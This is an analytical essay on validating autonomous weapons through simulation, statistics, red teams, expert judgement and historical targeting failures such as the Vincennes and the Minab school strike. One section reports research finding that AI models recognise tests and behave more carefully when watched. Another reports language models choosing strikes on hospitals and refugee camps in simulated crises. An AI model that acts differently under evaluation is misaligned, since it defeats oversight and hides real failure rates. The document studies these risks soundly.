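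- The sensor model works out what the weapon's camera would report from each position, including its mistakes.
- The communications model sets when the radio link drops out and how late messages arrive.
- The adversary model determines when convoys set out and what their drivers do once they know about the weapon.
- The weapon's own software turns the camera's simulated reports into actions. Ideally, the expert runs the same code that the weapon will carry. If the expert writes a simplified version instead, the simulation tests only the simplified version.

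Military planners can use existing software such as the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), which the US government owns. DSIAC's *Models and Tools*, a catalogue from a centre that distributes government software, lists its main users as the Pentagon's acquisition, analysis and research staff. AFSIM covers everything from submarines to satellites, and users assemble each simulated vehicle from interchangeable sensors, weapons and "movers", according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFSIM General Handout* (2022). It also models what each unit perceives, so a simulated commander can act on a false picture of the battle.

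Users choose how much detail to include in a simulation. A simple sensor model might assume that the camera spots a lorry three kilometres away nine times out of ten. A detailed model would calculate the effects of light, dust and viewing angle. The simple model runs faster, so they can simulate many more missions, but it can't show that dust blocks the camera's view.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

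Before relying on a simulation, the team should know which of three checks it has passed.

Verification means checking whether a simulation does what its designers intended. If they specified that rain halves the camera's range, a verifier makes it rain in the simulation and checks that the range halves. Validation means checking whether the simulation matches the real world closely enough for its purpose. Somebody has to test the camera in real rain, and may find that it loses three-quarters of its range. Accreditation is an official decision to accept a simulation for a particular use. An official might accredit one for estimating fuel consumption but not for predicting whether the weapon will mistake a bus for a lorry.

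Validation is the hardest of the three in war because nobody can measure how an enemy will behave in a battle that hasn't happened. Engineers can measure a camera or an engine, so an expert may have good evidence for some parts of a simulation but only informed guesses for others. The expert should tell the team which parts are guesses.

Weapons go through verification and validation too. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires both, along with realistic testing. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using modelling and simulation whenever feasible. The directive doesn't define verification or validation, and doesn't mention the accreditation of simulations, which separate Pentagon policy covers. The team should therefore ask for two sets of evidence, one for the weapon and one for the simulation that tested it.

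### Adding the fog of war

Devitt's main example of a useful simulation is a tool that makes AFSIM's simulated forces less well informed. *Modeling fog of war effects in AFSIM* (Tryhorn, Dill and colleagues, 2023) identifies features of sensors and communications that are vulnerable to the fog of war, meaning uncertainty about what is happening in a battle. The paper's Fog Analysis Tool lets an analyst load a scenario, degrade one of these features, run the scenario again and see whether the mission still succeeds.

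Devitt lists some of the settings. For a sensor, the analyst can increase the error in its angle measurements, change how many detections it needs before it starts tracking an object, or make it more likely to lose the object. For a communication link, the analyst can slow the transfer of data, lose parts of messages, or limit attempts to resend them. Small changes can matter a great deal. A one-degree error misplaces a lorry ten kilometres away by about 175 metres, perhaps into the next village. If a report arrives a minute late, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour has moved another kilometre.

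*Exploring Fog of War Concepts in Wargame Scenarios*, Tryhorn's (2021) master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, reports that changes to position error, the number of detections and the probability settings affected how often missions succeeded in tests of the tool. A follow-up article, *Applying Fog Analysis Tool to AFSIM Multi-Domain CLASS Scenarios*, extended the work to cyber, land, air, sea and space, and found that more fog disrupted decisions and task assignment in all five.

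These results mainly verify that the tool works as its designers intended, since simulated forces did worse with worse information. They don't show how much fog a real mission would face. Devitt also notes that the tool needed more development before it could enter formal verification and validation.

An expert team could still use a mature version to set a limit on position error, by increasing the error in steps until the simulated weapon starts attacking the wrong vehicles. If that happens at 60 metres, the directive could require the weapon to break off whenever its estimated error exceeds 40 metres. The team would also need to simulate an enemy broadcasting false navigation signals, because these could move the weapon's calculated position by a kilometre while its estimated error stays small.

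### How much do 3,000 clean runs prove?

Suppose the weapon completes 3,000 simulated missions without a wrongful attack. Its failure rate may still be above zero, because a rare failure might not have come up yet. Let *p* be the probability that a mission ends in a wrongful attack. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this probability to 5 percent:

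(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. This means that if the true rate were higher, the team would see no failures in 3,000 runs less than 5 percent of the time. Even at 0.1 percent, a force that flew 2,000 missions could expect two wrongful attacks.

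The formula requires independent runs, but simulated runs often aren't independent. An expert might write 30 traffic situations and run each one 100 times with small changes in wind or speed. If the weapon's success depends mostly on the traffic, the 3,000 runs provide little more information than 30 independent runs would, and the bound is closer to 10 percent.

The count of test runs also has to start over after a repair. If the weapon fails once in 3,000 runs, the bound rises to about 0.16 percent. Engineers will then probably fix the software, which means the earlier runs tested a different version. Repeating the same 3,000 missions would show only that the new version can pass them, so the expert should generate new ones.

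A bigger problem is that the bound applies only to the kinds of mission in the simulation. Suppose 5 percent of real missions involve something the simulation left out, such as a religious procession on the road. If the team knows nothing about how the weapon behaves then, it has to allow for failure every time:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 0.095% + 5% ≈ 5.1%.

More runs barely help, as the table shows.

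| Share of real missions outside the simulation | Bound after 3,000 clean runs | Bound after 300,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.001% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.001% |
| 12% | 12.1% | 12.001% |

The simulation can't supply the figure in the first column. The team could estimate it from the records of past missions by counting those in which something happened that no scenario included. If there were three such missions out of 60, the best estimate would be 5 percent, but with so few records the true share could plausibly be as high as 12 percent.

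The team can do more about what happens in those missions. If the weapon recognises nine out of ten unfamiliar situations and safely breaks off, it can fail for this reason in at most 0.5 percent of all missions, and the overall bound falls to about 0.6 percent. The team would need evidence for that nine-in-ten rate. It could ask people who had no part in designing the weapon or the simulation to invent situations, and keep the situations secret from the engineers until the test.

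### Why real missions fall outside the simulation

Simulations leave out some events because nobody thought of them, and others because the people demonstrating a system chose convenient conditions. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, quotes the systems-safety researcher David Woods on the "gap between the demonstration and the real thing". Simulation tools are now so good that people can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough.

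Schraagen gives the example of self-driving cars, which companies tested mostly in sunny California and Arizona. The cars struggled with rarer events, such as broken traffic lights. A human driver can predict what pigeons on the road will do, but a self-driving car might brake hard for them and be hit from behind. Driverless taxis have since entered regular service in several American cities, so developers can narrow the gap between testing and real use by collecting data on the same streets for years. Armed forces can rarely collect such data on an enemy's roads.

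Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021) point out in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that authorities use signals and sensors to make roads easier to drive on. An enemy makes a weapon's task harder, with jamming, false signals and camouflage.

An enemy chooses the conditions, which breaks the 3/*n* rule's assumption that future missions are random draws from the same mixture as the simulated ones. Suppose the weapon mistakes a school bus for a military lorry only when a tarpaulin covers the windows, and this happens in one simulated mission out of 10,000. The team will probably never see it in 3,000 runs. But an enemy who discovers the fault can put tarpaulins on every bus, either to waste the force's weapons or to make the force kill children and take the blame.

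Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that weapons work against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. One way to get that evidence is to use a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to defeat the system. Because a red team searches for faults, it is good at finding them, but its results can't go into the 3/*n* formula. If it fools the weapon in half of its attempts, the failure rate on an ordinary day may be far lower. The expert team therefore needs both random runs and deliberate attacks, and should report the results separately.

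### Simulating the planners and their software

Researchers have also simulated the decisions people and AI make before an attack. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled a human planner and an AI adviser who assess the proportionality of a strike together. They used system dynamics, which represents a situation as changing quantities that affect one another. The six quantities in the model were the human's expertise, the AI's competence, the pair's shared awareness of the situation, the human's trust in the AI, the AI's authority, and the human's mental workload.

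In their imagined mission, a cyberattack would shut down an air-defence network in a coastal city for an hour so that aircraft could get through. The attack might also cut hospital data links and disrupt the control of shipping. Maathuis and Cools set the starting values themselves, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust began at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and environmental uncertainty at 0.35. They made the AI's authority change according to this equation:

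change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

At the start of the simulation, this gives 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so authority rises. Later, trust collapses and authority falls sharply. The proportionality score is positive for only 44 percent of the mission window. Maathuis and Cools concluded that the planners would have to delay, abandon or redesign the strike.

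The 44 percent depends heavily on how Maathuis and Cools built the model. They made military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so the strike lost value when the human stopped trusting the AI, even though shutting down the air defences would have been just as useful as before. The share of an hour for which an attack is proportionate is also not a legal test, and the model can't establish whether a particular strike is lawful. The study had no human participants, and validation in other military settings is left to future work. A planning team could still use such a model to see how its assumptions interact. For example, trust in this simulation fell faster than the oversight rules could reduce the AI's authority, which suggests a delay worth looking for in a real headquarters.

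In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three existing large language models (AI systems that generate text): OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each crisis, one model played all six imaginary nations for 14 turns. Each turn, a nation could choose up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the 30 were military strikes, including five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

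| Model | Crises with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per crisis |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

Expected harm also grew as the crises went on. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, a casualty estimate based on three historical attacks. The average estimate rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test of a single model decision would miss this trend.

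The experiment shows that these models could choose plainly unlawful targets, and that the choice of model mattered. It doesn't show how often a model would do so in a real headquarters. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of actions may have encouraged aggression, and he had no human players for comparison. The rates also depend on how many decisions each crisis contained. Six nations with three actions on each of 14 turns could take 252 actions. If they used them all, LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes made up about 1.4 percent. That is still alarming, because one of those strikes may hit a hospital, but it gives a different impression from "two-thirds of crises".

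All three models are also old now, and none was a specialised military version. A team that plans with a language model would have to repeat the test on its own model, with its own instructions, over as many turns as the real planning would take.

### Experts around a table

A table-top exercise is a simulation that doesn't need a computer. People talk through a scenario and decide what they would do at each step. Between September 2020 and June 2021, UNIDIR held six of these exercises on autonomous weapons, with 198 technical, military and legal experts from 75 countries.

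Persi Paoli and colleagues gave the experts four scenarios from a land war between two states. The scenarios varied in the risk to civilians and in whether the target was fixed or mobile, occupied or empty, and in a known or unknown place. For each step of an attack, the experts chose among direct human control, a human in the loop, a human on the loop, and no human involvement.

| Step | What the experts tended to prefer |
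|---|---|
| Find, fix and track the target | The most room for autonomy, though lawyers wanted a human in the loop when civilians were at higher risk |
| Make the final checks before attacking | More human involvement when civilians were at higher risk, with lawyers leaning towards direct control |
| Attack | The strictest control in most scenarios, but an almost even split when the target's location was known and the risk to civilians was low or absent |
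| Assess the result | The widest range of views, with military experts more open to autonomy than the others |

The experts reached no consensus, though few chose either extreme. They also disagreed about lost communications. Some military experts saw the ability to operate without a link as an important advantage, while others worried that a commander would no longer know what the weapon was doing. The lawyers who accepted a human in or on the loop assumed that the link would hold, but it wouldn't in many of the missions Devitt has in mind.

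UNIDIR used the scores to start discussion, and Persi Paoli and colleagues caution that they aren't statistically significant data. The exercises covered only the attack, not the earlier planning, when an expert team would do its work. But the method would suit such a team. Some participants said they couldn't judge the scenarios without knowing more about the enemy's capabilities and their own side's forces. If a team's lawyer or engineer raises the same problem weeks before a mission, the staff still has time to find the missing facts. A table-top exercise can't estimate a failure rate, though, because nobody runs the weapon's software.

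### When the software recognises a test

Simulation is weaker evidence for systems built on recent AI models, because some of these models can detect when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and found evidence that this awareness made the models less likely to break rules covertly.

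Whether a system can detect that it is in a simulation matters little for a simple classifier that sorts vehicles into types, but it matters more if a force uses a language model to plan missions or coordinate a group of drones. A simulation offers many clues that it isn't real, such as unusually tidy messages, place names that don't exist, or the same village in every run. If the model behaves more carefully when it detects those clues, 3,000 runs without a failure bound only its failure rate in tests, and its failure rate on a real mission could be higher.

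The simulation expert can remove some of the clues that reveal a simulation by using recorded sensor data and real message traffic. The team can also compare the model's behaviour in obvious simulations with its behaviour in realistic ones. If it breaks more rules in the realistic ones, the team should disregard its clean record in the obvious ones. Equally good behaviour in both is somewhat reassuring, but the model may have recognised both as tests.

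## How reliable are expert teams' judgements?

An expert team with good simulation results still has to judge how much civilian harm is acceptable and how far to trust its software. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgement, mostly on people who answered alone. Evidence of how specialists perform together comes from military operations, where they usually have far less time than Devitt's team would have.

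### How many civilian deaths would be too many?

In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), De Wijze, Statman and colleagues tested whether experts apply proportionality consistently. They questioned 289 academic specialists in the law and ethics of war from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about two attacks, one on the enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small airbase. For each attack, respondents could permit it only if it put no civilians at risk, permit it however many civilians died, set a maximum number of civilian deaths, or say they had no reasoned view.

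The experts understood the rule better than the public did. They chose the two extreme answers less often, and they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, while the public barely distinguished between the targets. But the experts did not agree on a number. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* reports that the academics' median limit for the headquarters was 125 deaths, with 450 deaths between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart. The officers' median was 50, with 183 deaths between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Relative to the median, the officers agreed no better than the academics, since the gap between those percentiles was more than three and a half times the median in both groups.

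American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their counterparts from other countries, and agreed less among themselves. The researchers also varied details that should not have mattered, such as the order of the two targets and whether people saw another number first. These details affected the academics' answers as much as the public's, but had no significant effect on the officers'.

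The experiment probably overstates the disagreement within a single armed force. The participants had only a short description and had to name a maximum, whereas a commander usually judges a particular plan under rules of engagement that narrow the choice. But agreement under those rules comes from policy rather than from a shared understanding of what the law permits.

In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan said he and his fellow researchers had hoped experts could supply a rate for converting military value into permissible deaths, but the experts couldn't. The legal scholar Amichai Cohen concluded that people should focus on the process before an attack and the investigation afterwards. An advance control directive would suit that approach because it records the process. But two careful teams could follow the same process and still set different limits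 in their directives, one at 20 deaths and the other at 500.

Politics can also influence a lawyer's answer. In an earlier experiment, which the Israel Democracy Institute also summarises, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and two colleagues asked 331 lawyers and legal academics about a plan for a targeted killing. Its 16 versions combined four levels of importance with four levels of harm to people's rights. As the law requires, the lawyers were more willing to approve a plan with a more important goal or less harm. But on average, the probability of judging a plan proportionate was 91 percent for hawks, 78 percent for centrists and 52 percent for doves. Hawks and doves adjusted to the facts in much the same way, but hawks were more willing to approve plans overall. A commander who can choose the team's lawyer could therefore make approval more likely without pressuring the lawyer.

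### Trusting software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that this bias can lead people to favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

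Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested over-reliance and under-reliance on AI among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst. Some recommendations were wrong, and participants could change their answer. Over-reliance was more common among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew more.

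In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the study's statistical model predicts that cadets would follow wrong AI advice 8 percent of the time and the comparison group 18 percent. The cadets also responded to evidence of reliability, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference to them.

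Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 percent of trials, about the same share as the public. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include cadets who were right the first time and had no reason to change their answer. It is based on 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice.

The cadets may also be unusually well prepared. West Point teaches them about AI, and they took part three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but that it shows training could reduce automation bias.

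The two experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) came closer to real targeting. They involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a decision-support system that the military uses for targeting. Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and Shereshevsky (2026) describes the work, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. This shows that participants came to trust the software as much as the officers, which is an improvement only if the software was reliable enough to justify that trust. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but cautions that this is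 a single study with clear limitations.

In Australia, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found that labels imitating AI software made no detectable difference to trainee officers' decisions. They showed 81 trainees short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a remote gun and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried labels, and some of the labels were wrong. In one series of films, the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when the stranger held a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably help. The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have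 missed a moderate effect.

These results count against the idea that officers approve whatever a computer suggests. But an expert team could also make errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alarm. None of these experiments measured such errors well, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test them. They also cite a review which found that people make more errors of over-reliance with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A planner who has seen software produce a thousand sound reports may not check the next one, and a 12-minute survey can't reproduce that experience.

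### When does a group do better than its members?

Devitt's proposal assumes that specialists working together will notice what one person would miss. That depends largely on whether the specialists have different information.

Suppose five specialists review a faulty plan, and each has a 60 percent chance of noticing the fault. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1 percent. Now suppose that in one faulty plan out of ten, the fault is in a file that all five rely on, and nobody can detect it by reading the file. The chance that they all miss a fault becomes

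0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 1% ≈ 10.9%.

Adding five more specialists who read the same file would barely help, because the figure can't fall below 10 percent. Having one person check the file against a new photograph could help much more.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that people who forecast world events in teams were more accurate than people who worked alone. Team members could share what they knew, and events later showed who had been right. An expert team could benefit similarly when it estimates how many lorries use a road, but no later event will show whether it was right about how many deaths would be excessive. Averaging five members' limits on deaths would bring different teams' limits closer together without making them more correct.

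Groups can also share a bias. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) found that groups were as prone as individuals to several biases, including a willingness to take greater risks when facing a loss. Diverse groups did no better than like-minded ones. Roblyer (2009) found a related effect in experiments with officers and defence civilians. When a target was valuable and expected civilian casualties were high, participants told that their side was losing were less sensitive to the harm and more likely to support the attack. If everyone on an expert team believes the war is going badly, discussion may only make them more confident in a limit that is too loose.

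### The crew of the *Vincennes*

The *Vincennes* disaster of 1988 shows that a trained team can misread correct data. The US cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The Navy's official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the data the ship's Aegis system recorded. The data showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But an operator had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and crew members later told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The inquiry concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led them to distort the data unconsciously.

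Kahn and colleagues present this as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The inquiry gives a more complicated account, in which Aegis supplied the correct altitude and code, but people had to interpret them and pass them on, and the captain acted on what they told him.

An expert team would have weeks instead of minutes, so someone could recheck the altitude. But an early label also influenced how the crew read later evidence, and that can happen without time pressure. If an analyst marks a building as a barracks, a colleague who later sees a crowd outside may count them as soldiers.

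### Checking AI-generated targets in Gaza

There are conflicting accounts of how carefully people checked the targets that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems reportedly generated in Gaza.

An article in the legal journal JUSTICE (2026) describes a "Target Room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise the suggested targets. Only a military commander can then decide to use force. According to the article, the Israeli military uses AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and later stages include corroboration and legal review. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, quotes the Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran, who similarly calls Gospel a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. The Target Room is the closest thing to Devitt's expert team that armed forces are known to have used in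 war.

Press reports describe much briefer checks. According to a summary of these reports in *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, Lavender alone identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2024 Washington Post article, think early reports were probably wrong to say operators had only seconds to decide. In their view, the way Israel used Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were prepared to accept.

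Both descriptions could be accurate if the Target Room examined some targets and operators quickly approved others, but the public evidence doesn't settle this. Giving every target a full review would have been hard. At 30 minutes each, 37,000 targets would take 18,500 hours, or more than four years for a single team working 12 hours a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about 206 hours.

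If Kahn and colleagues are right, slower checking would have solved only part of the problem, because commanders had accepted a certain error rate before operators looked at any names.

Shereshevsky worries that fast targeting may also lead to far more destruction, even if every target is lawful. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or examine them all. In his illustration, a human process identifies 100 targets in a year, while an AI system identifies 50 in a day. A team that approves missions one at a time could judge each of them reasonable and never consider the total destruction.

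### Maven and the school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of US and Israeli attacks on Iran, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which draws on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, reports that the missiles were two American Tomahawks. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

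The death toll is also uncertain. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quotes Iran's ambassador in Geneva as saying that 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that Iranian officials also gave totals from 168 to 180, and quotes an Iranian-American journalist who said that no source outside the regime had confirmed them.

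The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the compound and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. That database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility.

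Staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the site into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose and coordinate targets. Kahn and colleagues cite an Army corps that had already used it to match, with 20 people, the work of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the invasion of Iraq. Before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the list-making that had once taken hours. American and allied planners had to prepare for a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

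The site became a recommended target for the first day. It went through a process that traditionally includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and none of them stopped the strike. The officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. If so, the personnel made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was sound.

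Palantir disputes that its software was at fault. A spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence. According to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and this has already caught some anomalies. That suggests such a check was feasible before the strike, but it doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned. The false classification predated the planning for the war, and people had failed to correct it. On the evidence so far, Maven let people process the mistake quickly and may have made some of its users less watchful.

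The officials also blamed staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

These explanations remain provisional because the Pentagon has not published its findings. In March, Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to investigate. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the main investigation had been almost complete for several months. That month, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable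 grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

Broude and Levy (2019) note in *Outcome Bias and Expertise* that investigators may consider only the information available at the time. Any judgement of the planners will therefore depend partly on what counts as available. The people who approved the strike may never have seen the analyst's note from 2019, but their own force had it, and anyone could have bought a satellite image that showed the school.

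### Would more time have prevented these mistakes?

More time would probably have helped the crew of the *Vincennes*. With another ten minutes and no gunboats nearby, somebody might have noticed that the aircraft was climbing. In Gaza, longer checks could have removed some mistaken targets if operators had access to other evidence about each person.

More time alone would not have been enough to catch the mistake at Minab. The rush before the war reduced the chance of finding it, but the database had been wrong for about nine years. A team that spent three weeks with the same database could have discussed the headquarters next door, the choice of missile and the best hour to strike, and still approved an attack on a school. It would also have needed to look for evidence that the site had changed. An expert team could make this a specific task by recording the date and source of every fact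 on which an attack depends, and requiring a recent image of any building that the machine may strike.

Preparation also changes how mistakes spread. Imagine 1,000 engagements in which separate crews each have a 1 percent chance of misjudging the target. On average, ten attacks will be mistaken, and news of the first may make the other crews more careful. Now imagine that one expert team sets the target description for all 1,000, with a 1 percent chance of an error that misdirects every attack. The average is still ten, but in 99 operations out of 100 there will be no mistaken attacks and the team's record will look perfect, while in the other all 1,000 attacks will be mistaken.

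The school was one entry in a list, so misclassifying it led to one attack. An error in the description of a target type would apply to every match the machine found, and it could carry over into later directives, much as Patriot inherited its rules.

One advantage of planning in advance is that other people have time to correct mistakes. A misreading in a ship's control room may last only a few minutes, too short for anyone else to correct it, whereas a written assumption can be reviewed for weeks before launch. One correction in that time protects every later engagement. A team should therefore put much more effort into checking the few assumptions that all its engagements share than into checking any single target. The checking should be done by someone who didn't write the assumptions and can look at different evidence.

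## Does approval in advance amount to human control?

An expert team can prepare a mission carefully and still send out a weapon that nobody can supervise. Whether people control that weapon depends partly on what counts as control. Since 2013, the British campaign group Article 36 has called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and many states have taken an interest in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute some of the phrase's success to its ambiguity. Governments can support it while disagreeing about what it requires.

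### Five views of control

Devitt asks when a commander is responsible for what a machine does later, without trying to settle what meaningful control is. She answers that the commander must have been free, informed and capable when deciding. A free commander may take advice but has to weigh it personally, and coercion, manipulation or automation bias would take that freedom away. An informed commander can reasonably foresee the consequences, and a capable one can do the job. Devitt doesn't think the delay between decision and result removes responsibility, since someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later. But a gardener can tend the garden in the meantime, whereas a commander can't adjust a machine that is out of contact.

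The Dutch government has taken a "wider loop" view, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. One reason to take this view is that many people shape an attack before it happens. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, cite an analysis that divides the decisions into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out a strike. They distinguish prior control, which leaves time for moral deliberation, from real-time control, which benefits from knowledge of the actual situation. They favor making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

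The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said in 2019 that control in the wider loop does not meet the requirements of the law of armed conflict. It wants people to supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. In 2021 it called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that are unpredictable by design.

Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, reject any single rule for all weapons. They give human control three purposes: to prevent unlawful harm when engineered safeguards fail, to keep somebody accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini's earlier *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* adapts a scale of five levels:

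1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. Software suggests targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects the targets, and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets, while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks targets under goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

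They would require level 1 or 2 unless states agreed on an exception for a particular weapon and use. Level 4 might be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming shells and missiles. An advance control directive for a machine out of contact falls under level 5, which they consider incompatible with meaningful control. They accept that limits set beforehand could be enough if they restricted time and area so tightly that every targeting decision could be reliably traced to a person.

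The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Devitt quotes at the start of her chapter, says that whoever verifies a target and initiates lethal force against it must have enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable. Devitt's planning process could meet these conditions, but nobody on the team verifies the particular target.

### An underwater vehicle on a three-week patrol

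An invented case shows where these views diverge. A navy sends an armed underwater vehicle to patrol a strait for 21 days, during which it can't receive messages. Its directive lets it torpedo one class of enemy landing ship, which it recognises by engine noise. The team expects these ships to carry troops. On day 15, one leaves a besieged port with 600 civilians aboard, and its engines sound the same as before. It is still a military ship, but sinking it would probably kill far more civilians than the military advantage could justify.

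On a strict reading of the directive, the commander approved this attack, because the ship fits the description. But the commander chose that description with troops in mind. Van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that whether a person has approved an attack depends on how much freedom the machine has to interpret its orders. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people have already made. Approval is less clear for a mine that waits for a certain sound, and even less clear for an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat.

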